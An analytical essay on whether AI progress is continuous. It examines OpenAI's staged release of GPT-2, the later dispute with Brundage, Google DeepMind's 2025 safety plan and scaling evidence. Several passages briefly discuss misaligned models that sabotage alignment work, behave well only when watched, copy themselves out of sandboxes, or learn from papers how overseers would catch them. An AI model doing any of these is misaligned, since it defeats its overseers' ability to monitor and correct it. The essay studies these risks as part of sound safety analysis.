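OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications*. The model had about 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that a neural network learns in training, and OpenAI had trained it to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. Given an opening, it could continue for a page or more in prose that often seemed close to human. Getting a good sample usually took a few tries. On subjects that came up often in the training text, such as Brexit or Miley Cyrus, about half the samples were reasonable. The model could do badly on technical subjects, and it sometimes wrote about fires burning under water.

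OpenAI published a much smaller version for researchers and withheld the full model, the training data and the training code. It feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, fill social media with abusive or faked posts, and produce spam and phishing messages. People could already do all of this by hand, but OpenAI worried that software would make it much cheaper.

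OpenAI called its decision to hold back the model an experiment and admitted that it was not sure the decision was right. It expected some other groups to be able to reproduce the model, but said that withholding it would limit how many could do so at first and give researchers time to discuss norms for what to publish and what to withhold. Biologists and computer security researchers had argued about such norms for years. OpenAI said it would discuss the strategy publicly again in six months.

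In May OpenAI released a second, larger version and called this step-by-step publication "staged release". It also began sharing the two largest versions privately with partners in AI and security. It thought the May version carried a much lower risk of misuse than the full model, and that many groups could already train something similar.

| Release, 2019 | Parameters | Share of the full model |
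|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8 percent |
| May | 355 million | 23 percent |
| August | 774 million | 50 percent |
| November | 1,558 million | 100 percent |

These are the sizes OpenAI used from August onwards. It had earlier put the two smallest versions at 117 million and 345 million.

### What the critics said at the time

The objections began within a day. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, described the reaction of academic language researchers as largely negative. Some thought that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI had no reason to withhold it except to attract the press. Packt Hub collected similar posts. Anima Anandkumar, a machine learning researcher, told OpenAI's Jack Clark that the company was doing the "opposite of open" by spreading fear and making the work impossible to reproduce. Mark Riedl, another AI researcher,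 called the decision a "win-win-win" for OpenAI because the work was good, withholding it made it look even better while stopping anyone from replicating it, and OpenAI got to talk about saving the world.

The complaint about reproduction was the hardest to answer, because it holds even if the model was dangerous. Outsiders could not test OpenAI's claims about a model they did not have, and a version with 8 percent of the parameters was a poor substitute. The charge of publicity-seeking is much harder to test. Nolan reported that OpenAI gave selected news outlets limited access to a demonstration. That would be consistent with a publicity campaign or with wanting the public to know what such models could do, and OpenAI could have had both motives.

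OpenAI had defenders too. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* argued that fake media had never been easier to make, and that people had never relied so much on social media for the truth. It held that weighing a model's potential misuse before releasing it was the only sustainable way to do AI research.

The press meanwhile told a simpler story. When the full model came out on 5 November, The Next Web's headline was *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019). OpenAI had not used the phrase "too dangerous to release" in its announcement, which expressed concerns and uncertainty.

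### What OpenAI learned between releases

In August, six months after the announcement, OpenAI published its follow-up together with the half-size model. Its partners at Cornell University, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain, had shown people real news articles and ones written by GPT-2. In one group, 72 percent judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83 percent for real articles from the *New York Times*. A person had picked the GPT-2 samples to imitate how a disinformation team would work, so the result reflects a human and a model working together, not the model's average output. OpenAI said that results like this made it more cautious about release.

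Detecting machine-written text also turned out to be difficult. OpenAI estimated that a practical detector would have to be right 99.9 to 99.99 percent of the time, while existing methods reached only the low to mid-90s. If one article in a hundred were machine-written, a detector that judged 95 percent of both kinds correctly would flag 95 of the 100 machine-written articles in a sample of 10,000. It would also flag 495 of the 9,900 genuine ones, so about five in six flagged articles would be genuine. At 99.9 percent, it would wrongly flag only about ten genuine articles and catch nearly all the machine-written ones.

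OpenAI had talked to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. The most surprising finding was that none of them had published a full-size model. Hugging Face, which builds language software, had decided against releasing its large version, and so had a team from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI that had built a similar model called GROVER. This is some evidence that the hoped-for norm had begun to form. But it was voluntary and fragile, and the chip maker Nvidia had meanwhile trained a model of the same type with 8.3 billion parameters, more than five times as many as GPT-2.

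By November OpenAI had better figures from Cornell. People gave text from the full model a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the half-size model released in August and 6.07 for the one released in May. The August model had slightly more than twice as many parameters as the May model and scored 0.65 points higher, while the next doubling added only 0.19. OpenAI gave that small gain as a reason for releasing the full model.

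Researchers on terrorism and extremism at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 by training it further on their own material, and produced versions that wrote propaganda for white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism. OpenAI's new detector caught about 95 percent of the full model's text, which the company considered too low for the detector to be used on its own. But OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", only some discussion of how GPT-2 might help with spam and phishing. It added that it could not know of every threat, and that determined people could build such models themselves.

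### OpenAI's sentence and Brundage's reply

In the March 2025 post, OpenAI presented its caution over GPT-2 in 2019 as the approach of a "discontinuous world" and contrasted it with iterative deployment, the approach of the "continuous world". A reader who knew nothing else about 2019 would conclude that OpenAI handled GPT-2 in the opposite way to how it releases models now.

Brundage praised most of the post but objected strongly to this passage. In remarks on X that Nolan reported, he wrote that the GPT-2 release was "100% consistent" with iterative deployment and had "foreshadowed" it. He said that OpenAI had released the model in steps and shared what it learned at each one, and that many security experts had thanked it for its caution. He added that none of this was based on thinking of AGI as discontinuous.

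He also warned that the passage made concern about risk look alarmist and shifted the burden of proof onto people who wanted to wait. This warning is about what OpenAI should do next, so it could be sound even if his account of the release were mistaken.

Brundage co-wrote the February announcement and was the first-named author of the May update, so he knew the subject at first hand but was also defending his own work. The 2025 post has no named authors, OpenAI did not respond to *Fortune*'s request for comment, and Brundage declined to add to his remarks. Nolan noted that OpenAI did not mention staged deployment in the post, although it had released GPT-2 that way.

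OpenAI's latest account is closer to Brundage's. In April 2026 Altman wrote that the company had been nervous about releasing GPT-2 because it was unsure how the model would affect society. He now considered the worry "misplaced", but said it had led OpenAI to discover iterative deployment. He therefore agrees with the 2019 critics about the danger and with Brundage about where the method came from. He does not mention any belief in sudden AGI.

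### The change of wording

The passage on OpenAI's website today differs in several places from the one some of its first readers saw, which Mowshowitz copied into his essay on the post.

| Mowshowitz's copy | Current page |
|---|---|
| "it leads to treating the systems of today" | "safety lessons come from treating the systems of today" |
| "a level of caution disproportionate to their apparent power" | "outsized caution relative to their apparent power" |
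| "when we didn't release the model" | "when we initially didn't release the model" |
| "social tensions, disparities and inequality" | "increasing social tensions and inequality" |

A copying error might explain one of these differences but is unlikely to explain all four, since the last comes from a different part of the post. OpenAI probably edited the text. If so, it did so quickly, because the post appeared in March 2025 and Nolan's article of 7 March already has the phrase "outsized caution". It is unclear which version Brundage was answering.

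The new wording presents the 2019 decision more favorably. "Disproportionate" implies that the caution was excessive, whereas "outsized" mostly means that it was large. The older version presents excessive caution as a result of believing in discontinuity, while the newer one presents caution as a way to learn. The word "initially" also corrects an omission, since OpenAI released the full model after nine months. The changes don't show why OpenAI made them. OpenAI kept the claim, which Brundage disputes, that it treated GPT-2 as it did because it saw AI progress as discontinuous.

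### Checking the account against the documents of 2019

The evidence for the claims in OpenAI's sentence about GPT-2 is uneven. The claim that fear of misuse drove the decision is well supported. OpenAI gave that reason in February 2019, in almost the same words it used in 2025, and its later conduct was consistent with it. Over the following months it paid attention to disinformation, extremism and the detection of generated text, and in November it explained its decision to release the full model partly by the lack of misuse. OpenAI may also have wanted publicity, but if that had been its only aim, it would have had little need for about six months of research with outside partners.

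The claim that the GPT-2 release was practice also holds up, at least in part. The OpenAI Charter, the company's 2018 statement of principles, had predicted that safety and security concerns would reduce its publishing. In the GPT-2 announcement, OpenAI quoted that line and described its decision as possibly the "early beginnings" of such concerns, which it expected to grow. It hoped that other researchers would use the episode as a case study. *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, a forum post about the decision, therefore argues that it was not out of character for OpenAI at all.

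By the end, the staged release mattered even more as practice. Other developers had released larger language models since August, so withholding GPT-2 could no longer protect anybody much. OpenAI wrote that it had kept to its staged plan anyway to give other developers a "test case" that would be useful for powerful models in future.

That is weaker than OpenAI's 2025 claim that the practice was for "the AGI moment". Its three main posts on GPT-2, from February, August and November 2019, are about publication norms and future language models more capable than GPT-2, and do not mention AGI. Practising for such models makes sense whether or not progress is smooth. If anything, it makes more sense when progress is smooth, because rehearsing with one system is more useful when the next one will be similar.

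There is little evidence that OpenAI believed AGI would arrive suddenly. In its Charter, the company expected AI to have "broad societal impact before AGI", so it did not foresee a leap straight from toy problems to AGI. It also promised to stop competing with another safety-minded project that came close to AGI first, and suggested that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. This promise is useful only if people can tell some time in advance that AGI is coming.

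Other passages in the Charter fit the 2025 account better. OpenAI wrote that one project might build AGI before the others, and worried that the last stage of development could become a race without time for adequate precautions. Both passages are consistent with expecting a leap, but neither requires one, and a race can leave dangerously little time even when every step is small.

The GPT-2 announcement itself suggests that OpenAI expected gradual progress. OpenAI called the model a direct scale-up of its predecessor, with more than ten times the parameters and ten times the data, and expected performance on language tasks to rise further with more computing power and data. This is close to continuity relative to inputs, although it concerns only language tasks. Staged release relies on the same idea, since watching how people use a model with 355 million parameters is a sensible way to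 prepare for one with 1.5 billion only if the two are alike in the ways that matter. OpenAI also had partners testing the full model privately, so it did not rely on this similarity alone.

A paper that Brundage wrote with Amanda Askell, who also helped write the May update, also bears on what the policy staff believed. According to the summary in Weights & Biases' *An Interview With Miles Brundage From OpenAI*, it discussed why companies might not develop AI responsibly without outside pressure. One reason was that "some people have predicted" discontinuous development, in which one company leaps years ahead of the others. So Brundage and Askell took the idea seriously as a possibility but attributed it to other people.

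This evidence does not show what everyone at OpenAI thought. In 2019, some of its leaders may well have expected AGI to arrive suddenly and supported caution over GPT-2 for that reason, without saying so publicly. "We used to view" may be an honest memory of unrecorded conversations. Even then, the belief would explain why some people supported the decision, but OpenAI's published case would not depend on it, because people can use a text generator for spam just as easily whether AI progress is gradual or sudden.

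Brundage's account describes the whole year better, but he overstates it. In February, OpenAI published the smallest model, withheld the largest, and promised only to discuss the matter again, without announcing a sequence of releases. MIT Technology Review wrote in 2019 that OpenAI had "revised its stance" in May when it moved to staged release. By November the company was calling this its "original" plan. Apart from its theory about AGI, OpenAI's 2025 description resembles what happened in February, when the company held back a model because of harms that had not happened yet, partly to set a precedent. Brundage's account is much closer to the full course of events through November, in which OpenAI released models in steps and used evidence from each step to inform the next.

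Even taken as a whole, the year-long staged release of GPT-2 falls short of iterative deployment as OpenAI now practises it. The full model already existed when the first version came out, so OpenAI learned from the stages whether to publish a finished model, not how to build a safer successor. It is therefore fair to say that the release "foreshadowed" iterative deployment, but too strong to call it "100% consistent" with that approach.

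### Judging the caution in advance and in hindsight

Almost everybody now agrees that GPT-2 did little harm. Mowshowitz wrote that the model turned out to have no impact, and that OpenAI's concerns look silly only in hindsight. In 2019 people were demanding that OpenAI release the whole model immediately, when in his view nobody understood what the effects might be. He worries about what people will conclude if they remember only that OpenAI looked foolish, without understanding exactly why the decision was a mistake.

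One harmless outcome is weak evidence about whether a small risk was real. Suppose that in February 2019 one person thought the full model had a 5 percent chance of causing serious harm, and another put the chance at 0.1 percent. No serious harm followed. The first person had given that result a 95 percent chance and the second 99.9 percent, so it favours the second estimate by a factor of only about 1.05. It would take about 60 harmless releases, each with the same two estimates, to favour the second by 20 to 1. If the first person had put the chance of harm at 90 percent, a single harmless release would have favoured the second estimate by about 10 to 1.

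OpenAI gave no probability of harm, but it admitted it was unsure of its decision, so its estimate was presumably nowhere near 90 percent. If it thought harm was unlikely but possible, the safe outcome does little to discredit its judgment. The critics who said in February that the danger was slight deserve some respect for forecasting correctly without hindsight, but a single correct forecast is also limited evidence of good judgment.

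The evidence that OpenAI's caution kept GPT-2 harmless is weak. OpenAI released the full model in November with a detector that it considered inadequate, and still no serious harm followed. The nine-month delay had given people some time to get used to machine-written text, but it had not produced a working defence. Immediate release would probably have been harmless too. This supports Altman's description of the worry as misplaced, judged by how things turned out, but it doesn't settle whether OpenAI was wrong to worry given what it knew at the time.

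OpenAI's partners later confirmed that people found GPT-2's text credible and that extremists could adapt the model. OpenAI was therefore right about what GPT-2 could do, but it overestimated how many people would misuse it. Jack Clark, who co-wrote the original announcement, discussed this kind of forecast in 2024, in remarks quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's weblog. He had come to think it hard to judge when predicted harms would arrive, on what scale, and how severe they would be. He called this a big problem for anyone who uses imagined future risks to justify policy in the present. He was thinking mainly of government regulation and was wary of powers that officials would be reluctant to give back, whereas a company can much more easily reverse a decision to delay one model.

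OpenAI's phrase about caution "relative to their apparent power" also depends on when GPT-2's power is judged. In 2025 most people compared GPT-2 with systems that could write working software, and it looked weak. In February 2019 they could compare it only with earlier systems. GPT-2 scored 70.7 percent on the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of common-sense reading, where the previous record was 63.7 percent and people score above 92 percent. It also wrote longer coherent passages than readers were used to. Its apparent power was considerable by the standard of 2019, and the caution was less disproportionate than it now seems.

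OpenAI also had a practical reason to wait. It published GPT-2's weights, the full set of learned parameters, so anyone could copy each version and OpenAI could never withdraw it. Mowshowitz says the point of iterative deployment is to try a model out while the developer can still turn it off, and he thinks that is what happened with GPT-2. This is only partly true, because OpenAI kept control of just the versions it had not yet released. ChatGPT, by contrast, runs on computers that OpenAI controls, so the company can change it or shut it down. Any GPT-2 trial that OpenAI might want to stop had to come before publication, and the closest it came to one was the private testing by its research partners.

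## Google DeepMind's assumption of approximate continuity

OpenAI left little written record of what it believed in 2019 about AI progress, which made the argument over GPT-2 possible. Google DeepMind's position is better documented. In April 2025, Shah and colleagues published a 145-page safety plan that defines the company's assumption about progress, gives reasons for it and draws conclusions from it. In its announcement, Google DeepMind (2025) called the paper a "starting point for vital conversations" with the rest of the industry.

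### The definition, and the four assumptions beside it

Shah and colleagues assume that general capabilities will grow "fairly smoothly and predictably" as computing power, research effort and data increase, with no large jumps relative to those inputs. The paper's summary has a looser version, in which there are no large jumps if the inputs grow fairly gradually. A developer that trained its next model with a hundred times the computing power could therefore see an enormous gain without contradicting the assumption, so avoiding large jumps depends partly on the developer. Neither version specifies how large an increase in inputs still counts as gradual.

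Progress must also be predictable. Capabilities could improve continuously and still accelerate unexpectedly, and a developer that had extrapolated the earlier trend would then have prepared for a less capable model than the one it built.

The plan rests on four other assumptions, which explain why Google DeepMind needs this one. The company expects developers to keep building frontier systems in the current way, by scaling up computing power and data and finding more efficient algorithms. It sees nothing that would stop AI from improving beyond human level. It does not know when very capable systems will arrive, but thinks 2030 plausible. It also thinks that AI able to do research could speed up the development of better AI, which could then speed up development further. Under these assumptions, the company has to prepare for systems beyond human ability that may arrive soon and after rapid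 progress, which would be close to hopeless without some limit on how much more capable each model can be than the last.

Continuity would probably not hold if AI were built in a radically new way. Shah and colleagues accept that such a change could bring its own rate of progress, and say they would have to "fundamentally reconsider" their safety approach in that case anyway. They think a new training technique within the current way of building AI is unlikely to beat the old one by a wide margin, but do not rule it out.

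### Why the calendar does not come into it

Google DeepMind makes no claim about how much AI will improve from one month to the next. In a footnote, Shah and colleagues add that a drastic enough acceleration would count as a jump, but only if capability accelerated relative to the inputs.

Shah and colleagues do, however, see a significant chance of a leap in capability in calendar time if AI systems start to do machine-learning research as well as experts. They would not count this as a failure of their assumption, because the AI systems' work is research effort, which is an input. When Samuel Albanie, one of the paper's main contributors, discussed its assumptions with Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP (2025) that July, the two treated continuity and acceleration as one topic. Google DeepMind can believe in continuity and still allow for runaway research only because its version of continuity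 does not imply slow progress.

### How much surprise the plan can absorb

Shah and colleagues allow for sudden improvements as long as these are not too large, too frequent or too general, so they do not need perfect predictability. They illustrate these limits only in general terms, so the cases below are invented.

| Limit | A surprise within it | A surprise beyond it |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Earlier models never managed to break into a test network. The new one succeeds 3 times in 10. | The new one succeeds 19 times in 20. |
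| Frequency | One model in two years turns up with an unexpected skill, and a team spends six weeks building safeguards against it. | Ten unexpected skills turn up every year, and each costs the same team six weeks. |
| Generality | A model suddenly becomes excellent at finding flaws in one type of software but still loses track of long plans. | A model goes from student to expert level in programming, laboratory science, persuasion and planning all at once. |

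The limit on the size of jumps rules out a single step from complete inability to reliable performance. Shah and colleagues admit that a smaller jump carries some risk, but argue that the harms they worry about most involve complex plans, which an unreliable system would botch. This argument is persuasive when one failure would expose the plan, but less so when an attacker can retry in private, for example by testing an attack on his own copy of the software, because an unreliable model will then very probably succeed at some point. Shah and colleagues themselves cite research showing that current models, given many attempts at a complex task, often succeed at least once.

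The limit on frequency concerns whether a developer has time to deal with the surprises that do occur. In the table, ten surprises a year would need 60 weeks of work from a team that has 52. Whether a developer stays within this limit depends on how fast inputs grow, even if capability has the same relation to inputs. Suppose that one surprise occurs for every two doublings of inputs. If inputs double every year, the team faces a surprise every two years, but if they double every month, it faces six a year and spends 36 weeks on them. Google DeepMind responds that AI would also help with the safety work, so the team would in effect be much bigger.

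The argument for the limit on generality is that a model with one outstanding skill will probably still lack others that it needs to accomplish anything in the real world. This is less reassuring when fewer skills are missing. Suppose that a serious cyberattack requires a system to find a flaw, exploit it, stay hidden and follow a plan for weeks. A system that can do one of these gains little from suddenly learning another, but a system that can already do three would then have everything the attack requires. So an unexpected jump in a narrow skill becomes more dangerous as general capability rises, even if such jumps get no bigger.

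Read strictly, the assumption requires an improvement to stay within all three limits. A model that went overnight from not knowing the rules of chess to beating grandmasters would exceed the limit on size, though this would presumably not worry anyone at Google DeepMind.

### What Google DeepMind concludes from it

For most risks, Shah and colleagues favour "observe and mitigate", in which developers release a technology in stages, watch for harm and fix what goes wrong. They point out that rules made too early can do more harm than good, citing airlines, where deregulation brought large economic benefits without making flying less safe. But nobody can observe and mitigate a harm big enough to damage humanity as a whole. Scientists on the Manhattan Project who worried that a nuclear weapon might ignite the atmosphere had to use theory to rule it out.

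Developers therefore have to take precautions against severe harm before the evidence is available, and precautions based on little evidence may turn out to be useless or disproportionate. Shah and colleagues respond by working now on the risks that foreseeable improvements could bring and deferring work on those that would require abilities not yet foreseeable. Deferring that work is safe only if the developer will see the risks coming, and they think it will because they assume that progress is approximately continuous.

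The continuity assumption lets Google DeepMind test its methods on each new model and find out which of its beliefs stop being true as models improve. The company plans for abilities that could plausibly appear over the "next several scales", meaning the next few large increases in inputs, without having to find methods that would withstand an arbitrarily capable system. If it forecasts that models will gain hacking skills, for example, it can first improve its detection of misuse. It can also strengthen sandboxes, the closed computing environments in which models run, before a model can copy itself out of one.

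This kind of extrapolation works only if the developer knows what its current models can do. Shah and colleagues value iterative deployment partly because users will probably discover abilities that the developer missed.

Goal drift is one of the risks that Shah and colleagues put off. A system that kept learning as it worked might form new concepts, and its goals might shift with them, so that its developers' training no longer held. Shah and colleagues think that current models learn far too little within a single task for this to happen. They add that today's designs give up some ability to reason through long sequences of steps in exchange for faster training, so drift might require a new design. They promise to keep monitoring how well models learn as they work.

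Mowshowitz suspected that they were already wrong about how distant this was. OpenAI's experience in July 2026 supports him a little, since its long-running model needed extra training to remember its instructions over long tasks. This failure is much milder, because a model can forget an instruction without acquiring a new goal, but it shows that what a model learned at the start of a task may not last until the end.

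The plan covers systems that match the top 1 percent of skilled adults. Shah and colleagues expect that overseers, with AI help, will be able to supervise systems moderately more capable than themselves, but not a superintelligence, whose abilities nobody can yet describe. They think automated researchers may have replaced human ones by the time superintelligence is possible. Each generation of aligned systems could then design and align the next, a process they call bootstrapping.

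Bootstrapping requires both continuity and earlier systems that developers have really aligned. Google DeepMind's other line of defence, which uses monitoring and access controls to stop a misaligned model from doing severe harm, would not be enough. A model that behaves only because people are watching has no reason to do its best at aligning a successor, and if it sabotaged original research, the sabotage would be hard to detect. Mowshowitz remarked that alignment work was the task people on the forum LessWrong had once most wanted to avoid giving to AI, because it is so hard to get right, but he could see no practical alternative left.

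Shah and colleagues expect to foresee the postponed risks in time, as long as safety research accelerates in parallel with AI. This condition could fail even if capability never jumped relative to inputs. They support it for the near future by observing that safety and capabilities research involve many of the same tasks, such as running experiments, so AI should speed up both. They call the longer term hard to predict and defer that question too. In December 2025 Shah discussed the plan's wider themes on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. According to a summary by the host, Rob Wiblin, Shah thought that safety research would largely keep pace even in an intelligence explosion.

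### The argument from cost

Shah and colleagues consider the evidence for approximate continuity relatively robust, but they also make a practical argument for it. The less predictable improvement is, the more a developer has to spend on protection against abilities that its next model probably won't have. A developer can meet an occasional surprise with an emergency effort, but it can't do that all the time. If improvement were completely unpredictable, adequate protection would be economically infeasible.

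Suppose each level of capability needs its own safeguards, which cost $10 million. A developer that knows its next model will be one level higher spends $10 million. If the model might be up to 50 levels higher, the developer must spend $500 million before it starts training, and most of that will probably go on safeguards for abilities the model does not have.

Preparing for unpredictable progress is expensive, which explains why a developer would want progress to be predictable and might plan as if it were. But the expense is not evidence that progress is predictable, and that has to be established separately.

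The argument also assumes that development goes ahead. A developer that could not feasibly protect people from what its next model might do could train a smaller model first or wait until protection became easier. Shah and colleagues consider only the extreme alternative, in which nobody ever builds AGI. They reject it because it would mean giving up enormous benefits, a decision they say requires significant evidence. But developers could also build AGI more slowly, and they have a reason to do so if unpredictability makes safety impractical.

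### Mowshowitz's objections

Mowshowitz's *On Google's Safety Plan* is a long and mostly admiring review. He thanks the company for stating its assumptions and accepts the other four, though he would be less sure about the future of the current paradigm. He calls the continuity assumption "scary as all hell". He thinks GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were already fairly discontinuous, at least as seen from outside, and expects more such jumps with much larger effects on society. As with Codex, how a release looks from outside is weak evidence about whether progress was continuous.

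His complaint about the limits is harder to answer. He finds it unclear how large, frequent or general an advance would have to be to break the assumption, and how heavily the plan relies on it. The paper comes closest to giving a number in its review of the evidence, where Shah and colleagues write that performance on a task almost never goes straight from chance level to above 90 percent in one round of scaling, and that the most worrying risks would take them by surprise only if performance jumped that way. But this number applies to single tasks, and they do not say that anything would happen if a model exceeded it. They give no number for a general jump, which would matter more.

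Google DeepMind could have set a threshold for treating the continuity assumption as broken. For example, the threshold could have been a model trained with three times the computing power of the last one scoring 20 percentage points above forecast across a broad set of tests. Any such threshold is partly arbitrary, but people inside the company would know in advance when to stop trusting the plan, instead of having to decide in the week a startling result came in.

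Mowshowitz objects most strongly that Google DeepMind has no plan for the case where the assumption fails. He accepts that it plans mainly for continuous progress, but thinks it should decide beforehand what to do if one of its experiments produces an enormous jump. In his view, the current plan amounts to pushing "the big red alarm button", and even that requires rules about who can push it, when they must, and what happens next. He wants the company to commit itself in advance because it would have little time and would be under great pressure not to push the button.

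The paper partly answers him. Shah and colleagues think powerful AI might arrive soon, so they chose safeguards that a developer could put in place at short notice. They design monitoring and access controls as if the model were an untrusted insider, which offers some protection however the model gained its abilities. They also allow for emergency efforts after a surprise. These are advantages over a plan that assumed a well-behaved model and plenty of notice. But a developer chooses its monitoring to suit what it believes a model can do, and after a large jump in capability that belief would be out of date. Their readiness to "fundamentally reconsider" the approach after a change of paradigm is sensible, but it isn't a procedure that anyone could carry out.

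A better defence would be that no plan could help with a discontinuous jump. *Continuity Assumptions*, an earlier forum post, holds that people facing a true discontinuity are usually doomed at the moment of the jump, but that if progress is continuous, overseers can notice some critical quantity rising more steeply and slow down or halt. Mowshowitz disagrees, saying that even a sudden leap to AI that makes all human economic activity obsolete would bring many unforeseen problems but not necessarily defeat.

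The value of a fallback plan depends on whether it could help after a sudden jump in AI capabilities. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer puts the chance of a huge jump at 10 percent. The last million dollars spent on its main safety plan lowers the risk of disaster under smooth progress from 4.2 to 4.0 percent, while the first million spent on a fallback plan would lower the risk after a jump from 60 to 55 percent. Weighted by the chance of each scenario, the main plan lowers the overall risk by 0.18 percentage points and the fallback by 0.5. If the fallback could do nothing after a jump, the developer should spend the money on the main plan. But even a small benefit can justify giving a fallback a small share of the budget. Deciding who may halt an experiment costs far less than a million dollars, and it would be strange if it had no chance of helping.

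Mowshowitz's last objection is that smooth gains in capability need not produce smooth changes in behaviour, because new strategies become worthwhile once a system passes some threshold. Shah and colleagues consider threshold effects the strongest argument against their position. They reply that other technologies have thresholds too, yet discontinuous progress in them is rare, so crossing one will probably have minimal impact. This reply addresses capability rather than the behaviour Mowshowitz was asking about. Shah seems to accept part of the objection. In Wiblin's summary, he thinks that a model's tendency to misbehave can shift a lot from one version to the next, so he wants developers to test for present-day harms, such as help with writing a suicide note, before every launch.

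### Google DeepMind's statement beside OpenAI's

Both companies use continuity to justify learning from weaker systems. In March 2025 OpenAI used the assumption mainly to defend releasing products. Google DeepMind uses it to decide which safety work to do now and which to leave for later, and treats release as only one of several ways to find out what a model can do.

Shah and colleagues also see a danger in releasing a model. Someone outside the company might find a better way to prompt it or connect it to other software, one that greatly increased what it could do and worked for anyone with ordinary access. Users would then have access to model abilities that had not passed a safety test, even though the developer had changed nothing.

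Google DeepMind is much more explicit about its assumption than OpenAI. It specifies what it assumes progress is continuous with respect to, which kinds of surprise it can tolerate, and which objections it finds strongest. OpenAI described a change of outlook but did not indicate how large a jump in progress would contradict it.

Google DeepMind states its assumption explicitly, but it is still hard to refute. An outsider who wanted to test it would need to know how much the inputs had grown, and developers keep most of that secret. When Shah and colleagues discussed a sudden gain by GPT-4, they had to rely on outside estimates of the computing power behind it. Research effort is even harder to measure, particularly if AI does some of the research, so an observer surprised by a new model can always suppose that more effort went into it than anyone knew. The company's own staff could test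 the assumption properly because they have the spending figures and the forecasts. OpenAI was vaguer about its theory but more willing to give dates. Anyone could check its prediction that AI would make only very small discoveries in 2026, and AI progress outpaced it.

Shah and colleagues called their approach exploratory and expected to revise it. Speaking for himself in the interview that Wiblin recorded on 4 December 2025, Shah, who heads AGI alignment and safety at Google DeepMind, still expected to see many of the problems in advance. According to *rohin shah on agi safety*, a LessWrong post that reproduces the interview, he also said that his teams often look between three months and five years ahead. This fits poorly with the paper, which measured its horizon in scales, or steps in inputs. The two horizons agree only while inputs grow at a steady pace. Five years is five doublings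 if inputs double annually and sixty if they double monthly, and no one could plan in detail for a system sixty doublings away.

Shah also opposes firm safety commitments by AI companies, because the best course of action keeps changing. He told 80,000 Hours that two or three years earlier, researchers had liked the idea of training models on more alignment papers so that the models could help with alignment research. Many now want to filter such papers out, since a model might learn from them how to play a malicious AI or how its overseers plan to catch it. His concern is reasonable, but a company that avoids binding commitments can also stop relying on an assumption without telling anyone. Shah would prefer outside evaluators with reasonable access who publish their findings, with redactions if necessary. They could compare Google DeepMind's forecasts with its results, which the public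 cannot do.

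## Evidence on whether capabilities grow smoothly

Unpredictable progress would have serious downsides, so Google DeepMind has reason to hope for continuity, but this isn't evidence that progress will be continuous. Shah and colleagues based their case for continuity on evidence available in early 2025. They argued that jumps are rare in the history of technology, that researchers can forecast broad test scores fairly well from computing power, and that jumps on single tasks are rare and partly due to how people measure performance. They also found the specific arguments for future jumps weak. OpenAI and Anthropic have since published figures from their own training programmes, and outside groups have tested much stronger models, so anyone can now check the assumption against newer data.

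### Jumps in older technologies

*Discontinuous progress in history* (2020), by Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts, examines 38 long-running trends, such as the height of the tallest structure or the speed of sending a message across the Atlantic. For each new record, they calculated how many years of ordinary progress it had brought at once. Ten events brought more than a century's worth in at least one trend. These included the first nuclear weapon and the first transatlantic telegraph cable, which carried messages in minutes or hours that had taken many days by ship.

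Grace and colleagues found about one such jump per trend per thousand years, which would put the chance of one in a given AI trend over the next decade at about 1 percent. They also found that about 1.4 percent of new records were jumps of this size, which would make the chance of at least one jump in ten records about 13 percent. The two rates give different forecasts for AI because its developers set records every few months, whereas shipbuilders could go decades without one. It is not obvious which rate applies. Both probably overstate how often jumps happen in technology generally, because Grace and colleagues looked for trends that people suspected of having jumps.

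A century of progress is also an odd threshold for a field that moves as fast as AI. The study would not count a model three years ahead of its developer's forecast as a large jump, but that developer would be in serious trouble. The study also measures progress over time, whereas Google DeepMind's assumption concerns progress relative to inputs. The first nuclear weapons followed a huge burst of wartime spending, so part of their jump might disappear if explosive power were plotted against money and effort. The history makes a hundred-year leap look unlikely, but it is much weaker evidence against the smaller leaps that would undermine a safety plan.

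### Forecasting test scores

Studies of language models are more relevant, because they plot performance against computing power. In *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024), David Owen of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, looked at eleven families of models. He fitted curves to the scores of weaker models and used them to forecast the scores of models trained with ten times the computing power. His forecasts of a combined score over many tasks were off by 6 percentage points on average and by up to about 20. Forecasts for individual tasks were off by 18 points on average.

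A developer that expected its next model to pass 40 percent of a broad set of tests might therefore find it passing 60 percent. Google DeepMind's plan could handle a surprise of that size. The single-task figure is more worrying, because the danger usually comes from a particular skill, such as breaking into networks, and forecasts of particular skills were about three times worse than forecasts of the average.

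Samir Gadre and colleagues, in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024), trained 104 models and used those that needed less computing power to forecast how well those that needed the most would predict text. The forecasts held up for models trained with 300 times as much computing power as the ones they were based on. The researchers could also forecast the average error on a collection of tests for models trained with 20 times as much. These are large gaps, but the largest model in the study had 6.9 billion parameters, only about four times as many as GPT-2.

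In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Yangjun Ruan and colleagues analysed the published scores of about 100 models instead of training new ones. They found that a few underlying numbers summarised how a model did on many different tests, and that model families differed mainly in how efficiently they turned computing power into those numbers. Using data from models weaker than GPT-3.5, along with GPT-4's scores on ordinary tests, they could predict fairly well how GPT-4 would do as an agent, working through tasks in several steps. Because the method needs those scores, it helps a developer guess what a finished model can do on harder tasks, but is much less useful for guessing what next year's model will do.

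This is Google DeepMind's best evidence, but a curve of scores against computing power is useful only while developers train models in roughly the same way. All three studies used models from before late 2024, when developers began getting a large part of their gains from a different stage of training.

### Emergence and the choice of metric

The main evidence against smooth progress comes from individual tasks. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), by Jason Wei and colleagues, calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models' results would not have predicted it. For example, GPT-3 models with up to several billion parameters could solve almost no short arithmetic problems, but the 13-billion-parameter model scored well above chance. The paper lists many similar cases.

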